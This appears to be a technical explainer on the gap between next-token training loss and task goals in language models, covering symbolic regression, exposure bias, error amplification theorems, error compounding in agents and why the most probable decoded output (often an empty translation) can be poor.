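# The gap between next-token training and task goals, and feedback during generation as a remedy

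## What does next-token training teach a model, and what do its users want?

A language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a procedure picks one, and the model continues from the longer text. Models of the same kind write computer programs, translations and mathematical formulas. Developers mostly train these models by next-token prediction. They feed the model existing sequences and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Users judge the output by a task goal, such as whether a program works, an answer is correct, or a formula fits their measurements. A model can get better at prediction without getting better at the task goal, or while getting worse at it. This is usually called objective mismatch.

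### Tokens and the training loss

The pieces are tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text, a common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. For example, Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, shows a vocabulary that includes "undoubtedly" but not "beeaaaach", so "beeaaaach" is split into fragments. In a formula, the tokens are operators such as "add" or "sin", variables, and parts of numbers.

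Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be a sequence of tokens and $x$ the input that the model starts from, say a question or a table of data. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole sequence into next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

If a model got every next-token probability right, it would also get the probability of every complete sequence right, so generating text from left to right loses nothing in principle.

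Training needs a reference $y^*$, a sequence that counts as the correct output for $x$. The token-level loss, or next-token cross-entropy, adds up minus the log-probability that the model gives each correct next token:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

An example model in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the phrase "So long and thanks for". If the reference continues with "all", that position adds −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, to the loss. This amount depends only on the probability of "all", so it is the same whether the remaining 0.56 is on sensible alternatives or on nonsense.

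Each term in the sum also conditions on the reference's own earlier tokens. Even if the model would have chosen a wrong second token, it is given the right one before it predicts the third. This is called teacher forcing, and it ends when training ends, because a model in use has only its own output to continue. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified this change from reference tokens to the model's own output as one weakness of the training method. It identified the word-by-word loss as another, since the people who evaluate translations and summaries score whole texts.

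Next-token training has survived because it is practical. It needs only reference outputs, so nobody has to judge the quality of the model's outputs during training. The loss is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in each weight would alter it. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) criticises the objective but still uses it for most of its training, because it takes little compute and runs in parallel on a very large scale. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of training for large language models: pre-training on huge collections of text, instruction tuning on requests paired with good responses, and alignment on human preferences between responses. The first two use cross-entropy.

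### From probabilities to a finished output

A trained model supplies probabilities, and something else has to turn them into an output. That something is the decoding procedure.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss the most probable sequence. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although one starting with B has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding also tends to produce dull, repetitive open-ended text, and Jurafsky and Martin say that large language models do not use it in practice for this reason.

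Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called the temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the textbook's example, which has a four-word vocabulary, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

Beam search keeps k partial sequences at a time, where k is the beam size. At each step, it extends each sequence by every possible token and retains the k most probable results. The computation grows in proportion to k, and the search is still approximate.

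In best-of-N, the model writes N complete outputs, usually by sampling. A scoring procedure rates each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The score need not depend on the model's probabilities. For a program, it could be the number of tests passed.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, assumes that a user has some measure of how acceptable any set of outputs is, and that the ideal generator would produce outputs in line with it. In most settings nobody can write this measure down, so every practical method maximises a stand-in, which for greedy decoding and beam search is the model's own probability. Whether probability is a good stand-in depends on the task, and the easiest tasks to study are those where a computer can calculate something close to the user's real goal.

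### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is such a task. The input is a table of numbers in which each row has some variables $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and a value $y$, and the aim is to find a human-readable formula $f$ with $y \approx f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The classical method, genetic programming, keeps a population of candidate formulas, selects those that fit best, and mutates and recombines them. It has to start from scratch for every new table.

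Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, tried to let a model learn from experience instead. *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression* (2025) credits them with the first proposal to pre-train transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on millions of synthetic regression problems. Their system is NeSymReS. Its training data cost almost nothing, because a program can make them:

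1. Draw a random tree, with operators at the branching points and variables at the leaves.
2. Insert random constants, which gives a complete equation.
3. Draw random input points and calculate the equation's value at each.
4. Store the resulting table as the input and the equation as the reference.

The equation goes into the model as a sequence in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments, so brackets are unnecessary. For example, cos(3x) becomes `cos mul 3 x`. The network's encoder condenses the table into an internal representation, and its decoder uses that representation to write the equation token by token. NeSymReS has about 24 million weights and was trained on about 225 million distinct equations. Sato and Sato (2026), in *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, write out its loss, which is the token-level loss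 above with the table in place of $x$. This loss has no term that measures how well a formula fits the table.

NeSymReS measures how well its equations fit the data only after the decoder has generated their skeletons, which have placeholders for the constants. Beam search produces 32 skeletons. For each one, a numerical optimiser, BFGS, adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the squared error, and the system keeps the equation with the smallest error. It also penalises length, but the penalty is only 10⁻¹⁴ per token, so it affects the choice only between equations that fit almost equally well.

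*End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) changed the treatment of constants. Its model, E2E, has 86 million weights and generates the constants along with the rest of the equation, writing each as three tokens for sign, digits and exponent. BFGS then refines the constants, starting from the model's predicted values. On the paper's synthetic test problems, the average fit score (R², defined below) was 0.62 for the raw equations and 0.68 after refinement. When BFGS started from random constants, the score fell to 0.44, about the same as the 0.43 of a skeleton model trained in the same way. The paper also replaced beam search with random sampling, which gave more varied candidates, because the beams filled with near-copies such as sin(x), sin(1.1x) and sin(0.9x).

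Most later systems follow this pattern. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, describes most pre-trained methods as transformers that translate sample points into the tokens of a formula.

Two quantities make up the goal. The first is fit, for which the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the formula's value on row $i$ and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the observed values. A perfect formula scores 1. A formula that always returns the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit, so a single wild prediction can ruin an average over many problems; Kamienny and colleagues count such cases as 0.

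The second is complexity, meaning the size of the equation. Kamienny and colleagues count the nodes of the expression tree. Others count the tokens in prefix notation, which gives the same number unless a constant takes up several tokens. Size matters for extrapolation as well as readability. According to *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026), existing pre-trained transformers often produce complex formulas that fit the given data well but fail outside their range.

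### One function, two spellings

For example, the reference might be $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$, or `add mul x1 x1 mul x1 x2` in prefix notation, with two candidates to compare. The last column gives R² on four data points, with $(x_1, x_2)$ equal to (1, 3), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 3).

| Sequence | Function | Positions that match the reference | Tokens | Value at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
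| `add mul x1 x1 mul x1 x2` | $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$ | 7 of 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| `mul x1 add x1 x2` | $x_1(x_1 + x_2)$ | 1 of 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| `add mul x1 x1 mul x1 x1` | $2x_1^2$ | 6 of 7 | 7 | 2 | 0.66 |

The first candidate computes the same function as the reference with fewer tokens, but their tokens match only at the fourth position. The second candidate differs from the reference by only one token, but it computes a different function.

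Counting matches is a simplification, since the loss is computed from probabilities, but the loss can also be lower for a model that gets the formula wrong. Suppose one model reading this table gives the opening token "mul" a probability of 0.95 and "add" 0.05, and makes no mistakes after either. Its loss on the reference is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. A second model gives 0.95 to each of the first six reference tokens, and at the last position gives 0.6 to `x1` and 0.3 to `x2`. Its loss is about 1.5. Under greedy decoding, the first model writes $x_1(x_1 + x_2)$, which is correct, and the second writes $2x_1^2$, which is wrong.

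Several groups have made this argument. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) gives the example of $x_1(x_2 + \sin x_3)$ and $x_1 x_2 + x_1 \sin x_3$, which have the same fitting error on any data but different cross-entropy. For the same reason, Otte and colleagues call token matching "a loose surrogate at best".

It is less clear how much the argument proves, because it concerns one training pair and training averages over millions. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Such a model would spread its probability over the correct spellings and give none to a function that the table rules out. The example is therefore a problem only for models that fall short of this ideal, as all real models do.

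One experiment suggests that the spelling problem is only a minor cause of wrong equations. In *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers, and raised the same concern about equivalent formulas. They then ran their reference formulas through SymPy, an algebra program that simplifies expressions and puts their parts in a fixed order, which removes many of the alternative spellings. This lowered the training loss but did not change accuracy on test problems, and they concluded that the hard part of the task is the mathematics. The experiment is also a clear case of a lower loss that did not lead to better outputs.

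### The claim about feedback

*Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2023) makes two independent claims about models that generate equations. The first is that token-level training leaves a gap to the task goal, because a model can write equations that closely resemble the reference but fit poorly or are needlessly complex. The second is that feedback during generation can close the gap. NeSymReS and E2E already calculate the fit of their candidates, but only once the candidates are complete. During decoding, beam search and sampling use only the decoder's probabilities. Shojaee and colleagues leave the weights of the pre-trained model (the base model) unchanged and add a tree search that completes partial equations, scores them for fit and size, and uses the scores to choose the next token. Using a score of the goal to steer an output or to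 select among finished ones is called inference-time feedback.

Even if next-token training doesn't match users' goals, feedback during generation may not fix the mismatch. A search that takes all its proposals from the base model may never find a good equation if the model gives such equations almost no probability. Scores can also be misleading, as when a formula fits the rows of a table but fails everywhere else.

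A rival remedy also rests on the first claim, but addresses the cause by training the model on the goal itself. Ranzato and colleagues did this in 2015 for translation, summarisation and image captions. Otte and colleagues now do it for equations, with a second training stage that rewards fit on held-out data and penalises size. At test time, their system draws independent samples, refines the constants and returns the equations with the best trade-offs between fit and size. They left out guided search, arguing that the second stage had already shifted the model towards strong candidates.

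## Why can a lower training loss fail to give better outputs?

Alternative spellings explain only a small part of the gap between the loss and the task goal. The gap has three more general causes. First, the loss depends on the probability of each reference token, regardless of how a wrong token would affect the result. Second, the loss is lowest for a model that imitates its data exactly, including its mistakes. Third, the model is trained on correct prefixes but has to continue from its own output when in use. Theorems prove the second point and also show when errors grow with the length of the output and when they need not.

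### Some wrong tokens cost more than others

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) traces the term "objective mismatch" to model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses the predictions to choose what to do. The most accurate predictor may not lead to the best choices, because some predictions matter more to the task than others. Lambert and Calandra see a similar mismatch in next-token training.

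Suppose a program has 51 tokens. One is a comparison operator that decides whether the program works, and the other 50 are things like variable names, where several choices would do. Model A gives the right operator a probability of 0.9 and every other reference token 0.5. Model B gives the operator 0.5 and the others 0.52. Model B's total loss is lower by about 1.4, because its small improvements on the 50 other tokens add up to more than its higher loss on the operator. But half of the programs sampled from model B are broken, compared with a tenth of model A's.

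Constants in equations have the same problem. E2E writes the digits of a constant as a single token. If the reference is 3.141, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 3.142 or on 9.000, even though 3.142 would fit the data better.

A language model with lower loss doesn't reliably favour true statements. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared models of different sizes and looked for texts that the smaller ones favour. Corrupted and factually wrong texts didn't reliably qualify, because large models, which predict human writing better, can favour them too.

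Like alternative spellings, this is a problem only when the model does not match the data's probabilities. The weighting then determines which errors remain.

### A perfect imitator is only as good as its data

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a guarantee for imitation. Let $r$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a finished output, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the model generates by plain sampling, then

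$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[r] - D_H$$

The source is whatever process produced the training data, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's and the source's distributions over complete outputs. This distance is the square root of a sum over all possible complete outputs, in which each output contributes the squared difference between the square roots of its probabilities under the model and the source. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and √2 if they have no output in common.

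For example, suppose there is only one right output and one wrong output, and the source is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. The distance is then about 0.14, which guarantees that the model scores at least 0.76. Its actual score is 0.80.

The inequality also holds for $1 - r$, so the model's expected score can't exceed the source's by more than $D_H$ either. A perfect imitator has a distance of 0, so its expected score equals that of its data. If 30% of the programs in the data fail their tests, so will 30% of the programs it samples. An imperfect imitator might happen to do better than its data on some score, but training doesn't favor this, because $r$ doesn't appear in the loss. The training method has to work for every possible score at once. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the largest shortfall over all such scores equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference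 between the probabilities that the model and the source assign to any set of outputs. Keeping the shortfall small on every score therefore requires the two probabilities to be close for every set.

In symbolic regression, each table comes from its reference equation, so every reference fits its table perfectly. A model that imitated the data perfectly would also write equations that fit. But if some of the randomly generated equations are longer than necessary and nobody simplifies them, that model would write needlessly long equations just as often.

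This ceiling applies to plain sampling. Selecting among samples by their score changes the distribution of outputs, so best-of-N can score higher than the training data if the model assigns enough probability to good outputs.

### The model's own output as input

Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term exposure bias for the effect of teacher forcing on generation. After its first mistake, the model has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, and further mistakes may follow. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes how models of the time had trouble recovering after an unlikely prefix and went on to produce seemingly random symbols.

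One repair is to replace some reference tokens in the training input with the model's own predictions. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this alone leaves the training targets unchanged, even when they no longer fit what the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth position is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". Their method, MIXER, instead trains on a score of the whole output.

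Researchers can measure exposure bias if they have a teacher, a model whose probabilities are treated as correct. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure from earlier work that adds up how far a student model's next-token probabilities diverge from the teacher's as the student continues its own text. Exposure bias is the percentage by which this total exceeds what it would be on prefixes written by the teacher. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the student's error on reference prefixes and on its own prefixes widened as the responses got longer.

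A theorem describes when ordinary fine-tuning, which weights all tokens equally, can bridge this difference between training and use. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it cannot, which is too strong as a general statement.

The theorem comes from imitation learning, which studies how a machine can learn a task such as driving from an expert's recorded actions. If a learner errs with probability $e$ at each of $H$ steps, the chance of at least one error is up to $eH$. An error may lead to situations the expert never met, where the learner could lose up to one point at every remaining step. The older, more pessimistic analysis in this field therefore put the expected loss at order $eH^2$, quadratic in the number of steps.

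Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth isn't inevitable. They assume that the model class, meaning all the models that training could produce, contains the true source. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model that minimises the token-level loss satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training sequences and $|\Pi|$ the number of models in the class. The length $H$ does not appear. By the chain rule, the sum of the next-token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole sequence, so teacher forcing already fits the distribution of whole sequences.

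Longer sequences give more chances for error, but they also contain more evidence about each step. For example, $n$ sequences of $H$ coin tosses are enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about $1/\sqrt{nH}$. The squared error per toss is therefore about $1/(nH)$, which adds up to about $1/n$ over $H$ tosses, whatever the value of $H$.

The result requires that the total score stay within a fixed range as the output gets longer, and that the model use the same weights at every position, as transformers do. Without shared weights, the number of possible models grows with length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an expert player of an Atari game. With the score scaled to a fixed range, neither model got worse as the task got longer. Small experiments with text gave largely the same result, but less clearly.

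### When no model in the class matches the data

The assumption that the model class contains the true source is strong. A network of fixed size is unlikely to represent the exact distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student may be unable to match a larger teacher. Statisticians use the term misspecification when the class does not contain the true source. Misspecification may also account for some of the exposure bias that researchers find in students, since their measurements do not separate the two effects.

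Under misspecification, training may select a much worse model even when a good one is available. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for some well-behaved model classes, the best model's squared Hellinger distance from the source is at most $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training yields a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant cap, where $H$ is the number of tokens. They call this error amplification. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall in score rises from 0.01 to about 0.3. Particular scores may have smaller shortfalls, since the guarantee covers the worst one.

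Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example small enough to work through. Every output has $H$ tokens, each 0 or 1. One prompt in $H$ is of a rare kind, and its correct output is all ones. After the common prompts, each token is a fair coin flip. The model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. Raising it makes a 1 much more likely after rare prompts and slightly more likely after common ones. For $H = 100$, their formulas give these values:

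| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 after a rare prompt | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a 1 after a common prompt | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Average loss, above that of a perfect model | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Training selects $\theta = 1$, which has the lower loss but is four times as far from the source. The lower loss doesn't make the outputs better. After a rare prompt, the model still almost never writes a hundred ones, because $0.73^{100}$ is practically zero, and after common prompts its outputs are now slightly wrong. With $H = 10{,}000$ the losses hardly change, but the squared distances are about 0.0002 and 0.06, which differ by a factor of roughly 300.

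A lower training loss can fail to give better outputs because log-probabilities have no lower limit. A prompt that comes up once in $H$ times can add at most $2/H$ to the squared distance, however badly the model does on it. Its contribution to the average loss doesn't shrink in this way, because the log-probability of its output falls with every extra token. The model therefore trades accuracy on common prompts for a slightly higher probability of outputs that remain very unlikely. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

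Exposure bias plays no part here, because no token depends on the tokens before it and a mistake therefore cannot cause later ones. Errors can grow with length even without exposure bias, and mixing the model's own output into the training prefixes would not change this.

### Can a different training method avoid the growth?

Rohatgi and colleagues use "next-token prediction" to mean any method that minimises a sum of losses over positions. They proved that every method that builds the model one position at a time can end up with a squared distance of order $H$ times the best available. This limit, the next-token prediction barrier, holds even if the method has complete knowledge of the source.

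The proof concerns models with separate weights for each position, whereas transformers share weights across positions. The best available squared distance in its construction is also only $2^{-H}$, which for 100 tokens is less than $10^{-30}$, so even a distance a hundred times larger is negligible. The growth under the ordinary log loss is better evidence of a practical problem, because it also occurs with shared weights and larger errors, as in the example of Jiang and colleagues.

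The training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator achieves a squared distance within a constant factor of the best, whatever the length. It compares candidate models in pairs, using the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole training sequence. A function keeps each ratio's contribution between −1 and 1, so that no single sequence can dominate. For each candidate, the method finds the rival that outscores it by the most, and it selects the candidate for which this margin is smallest. This requires searching over all rivals for every candidate, which is impractical for a neural network.

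Rohatgi and colleagues studied whether a fast method can do as well for autoregressive linear models, which calculate a fixed list of features from the text so far and learn only how to weight them. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every fixed power of $H$. They left open whether one could achieve a factor such as the square root of $H$.

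Jiang and colleagues proved that, when there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can reduce the factor to the order of $\sqrt{H}$, or of the number of weights if that is smaller. At 10,000 tokens, the factor would be about 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Their algorithm reduces the influence of the few training sequences that would otherwise dominate, and adds back a small share of the ordinary training signal, of order $1/\sqrt{H}$. They also proved that no fast method that returns a model from the class can do better for every number of weights, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

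It is unclear how much of this applies to large transformers, because the lower bounds describe worst cases and the linear models keep their features fixed, while a transformer learns its own. Rohatgi and colleagues also question whether their measure of misspecification suits language model pre-training, where even the best model may be far from the source.

### Must errors compound exponentially?

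In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the popular argument, which goes further than any of these theorems, that autoregressive language models are doomed because their errors compound. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, gives the usual example, in which each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, so an output of 100 tokens is entirely right only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time.

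*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions this arithmetic needs: every step has the same independent probability $p$ of being right, and the model never corrects a mistake. The probability of success over $t$ steps is then $p^t$, which falls to one half at $t = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, or about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives exponential decay more formally from similar premises. It assumes that errors add up and never cancel, and that every step has at least some fixed probability of an error too large to tolerate. If only an exact match counts as correct, a single wrong token makes the whole output wrong.

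Foster and colleagues prove that next-token training does not inherently produce this fixed probability. If the model class contains the source of the training data, training on longer sequences lowers the error per token enough to cancel the extra length. Otherwise, errors can grow with length, but the bounds for well-behaved classes are proportional to $H$. These bounds do not rule out exponential decay in a particular model, since $1 - (1-e)^H$ is close to $eH$ while it is small. The theorems therefore show that exponential decay is not inevitable, but leave open whether it occurs in current models.

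Training loss measures how closely a model's outputs match the source of its training data, not whether they are correct. If people make a mistake in 1% of steps and never correct it, the success rate of a model that imitates them perfectly still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

### How errors grow in recent models

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a simple task. The model has a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

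Researchers tested the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors, got worse when it did. This effect is close to exposure bias in its original sense.

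Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. However, these models also drop their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and removing the history helped the other models too, so the comparison doesn't show that the training was responsible. In a test of how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its errors were independent, 80% accuracy over that many additions would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

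Recovery within a single piece of reasoning is less reliable. *Re²* (2026) cut off incorrect solutions after their first 20% and had the model finish them. In most cases, the model was much less accurate than when it started again. This gives some support to the assumption that models do not correct themselves, though that assumption is too strict. *SokoBench* (2026) tested planning in puzzles with corridors of different lengths. As the corridors got longer, accuracy stayed acceptable at first, then declined, then collapsed almost completely. The paper attributes this pattern to a small, constant chance of miscounting at each step, but that alone would make accuracy fall from the start. Something else, such as some tolerance for small slips, must explain the initial plateau.

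Most of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, which measures how AI agents' success depends on the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Gus Hamilton later did an analysis in which every model's failure rate seemed to decline during a task, and Ord withdrew his proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

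*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that such curves can't support the new conclusion either, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The overall failure rate appears to be 3.3% per minute over the first 10 minutes and 1.2% per minute over the next 90, even though each task's own failure rate is constant.

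Zhao therefore ran a controlled experiment in which Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before. The 48-step problems began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step problems. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when more steps followed. The second half also went much worse than the first. The share of 48-step runs that were right to the end was about 50 percentage points lower than expected from a constant failure rate. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same opening steps when the problem was longer.

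In a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, most of the loss on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more steps. Errors in these models increase with length partly because a longer problem makes each step harder, even the steps before any mistake. The error rate on short problems is therefore a poor predictor of success on long ones.

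## Is the output a model finds most probable the best one?

Greedy decoding and beam search look for high-probability outputs, on the assumption that these are good. The guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues give for imitators does not support this assumption, because it covers outputs drawn at random, and the most probable output may be very different from a typical draw. The assumption failed badly in machine translation. It is more reliable in tasks with one right answer, and since 2025 several groups have used a model's probabilities to improve its reasoning, with mixed results.

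### The most probable translation is often empty

A larger beam usually finds a more probable translation, but not always a better one. Eikema and Aziz recount in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that several studies from 2017 onwards found that translations got worse once the beam grew beyond a certain size.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, went to the limit and found the most probable translation of all. They could not check every candidate, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their search works as follows:

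1. Run beam search and take the log-probability of its translation as the bar to beat.
2. Extend one partial translation token by token, trying the end marker first, and go back to the alternatives later (depth-first search).
3. Drop any partial translation whose log-probability falls below the bar.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats the bar, raise the bar to its log-probability.

The search can safely drop any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete translation found so far, because each further token multiplies the partial translation's probability by a number below 1. When no partial translations are left to extend, the best complete translation found is the most probable one under the model.

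The experiment used 2,169 English sentences from WMT, a yearly translation competition, and a standard transformer that translates into German. BLEU measures how much the output overlaps with a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the optimum | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

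For more than half of the sentences, and almost all of those over 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable one. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone, so beam search with beam size k keeps it after the first step only if the end marker is among the k most probable first tokens. It rarely is when k is 10. Larger beams keep more translations that end early, so the output gets shorter.

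Short outputs have an advantage because their probability is a product of fewer token probabilities. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives typical log-probabilities of about −0.40 for each token of a reference translation and −8.94 for the empty translation, a probability of roughly 1 in 7,600. At −0.40 per token, a 20-word translation has a log-probability of about −8.0, so it is more probable than the empty one. A 23-word translation would have about −9.2, making it less probable than the empty one.

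Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes this worse because it trains the model to leave a little probability on every wrong token, including the end marker at the very start. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that the most probable output was empty for 65% of sentences with label smoothing and 35% without it.

Correcting for length helps only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones barely exceeded that minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave translations of about the right length. But on the subset of sentences they could search this way, exact search scored 36.4, still below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

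### A perfect model can have a bad optimum

Even a model that matched its training data exactly could have the problem that Stahlberg and Byrne attributed to the model. Suppose a sentence has 98 good translations, each with a probability of 1%, and 2% of the translators left the line blank. The blank is then the most probable output, although 98% of random samples are good.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out how much noise this takes. If there are $G$ equally likely good outputs and a share $\varepsilon$ of the data consists of $B$ equally likely bad ones, a bad output is the most probable whenever

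$$\frac{\varepsilon}{B} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{G}$$

With 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad output to be the most probable. But if a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts and there are again 10 bad outputs, a share of about $10^{-29}$ is enough. No realistic cleaning could reduce the share of bad data below that.

The most probable output can also be better than a typical sample. If every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelt, fewer than one sampled story in 30,000 will be free of errors. Yet the most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be spelt correctly than to be misspelt in any particular way. Searching for the most probable output therefore removes errors that can take many forms, but brings out errors that always take the same form.

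Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion weights, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer, as expected from the calculation.

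### Choosing the most typical sample

If the good outputs share most of the probability, a decoder can look for what they have in common. This is the idea of minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$, and the decoder returns the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

Here $h$ runs over the samples, and $u$ measures similarity, usually with a metric that researchers also use to compare a translation with a human reference. In the example with the 98 good translations, suppose any two different good ones have a similarity of 0.6 and a blank has no similarity to anything but another blank. A good translation then scores about 0.59 on average and the blank 0.02.

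Eikema and Aziz tested this with 30 samples per sentence, measuring similarity with the METEOR metric. On test sentences, the method beat beam search for translation from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and Sinhala, for which there was little training data. It was slightly worse in the opposite directions and clearly worse from English into German (31.5 against 34.9). These comparisons favor the method, because the final scores were also computed with METEOR. Yan and colleagues cite later work that got better results by using a neural network trained to judge translations as the metric, and others have used such metrics to guide the search itself. The method takes considerable computation, since 100 samples require 10,000 comparisons.

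Yan and colleagues also found a reason to work with samples. Ranking the ten most probable translations of a sentence by the model's probability matched their ranking by quality hardly better than chance, but with 200 random samples the match was clearly better than chance. The probabilities could roughly separate good translations from bad ones, but not among the most probable translations, which are the ones beam search is designed to find.

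### One right answer

Morphological inflection is the task of putting a word into a given grammatical form, such as the German *Bruder* (brother) into the genitive plural, *Brüder*. Nearly every input has exactly one correct output. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) used exact search to find a transformer's most probable outputs in 90 languages, and none of them was empty. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output in less than 1% of cases. Larger beams did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.34% with greedy decoding and 90.37% with exact search. The most probable output typically had a probability of about 54%, and the empty string about 0.1%.

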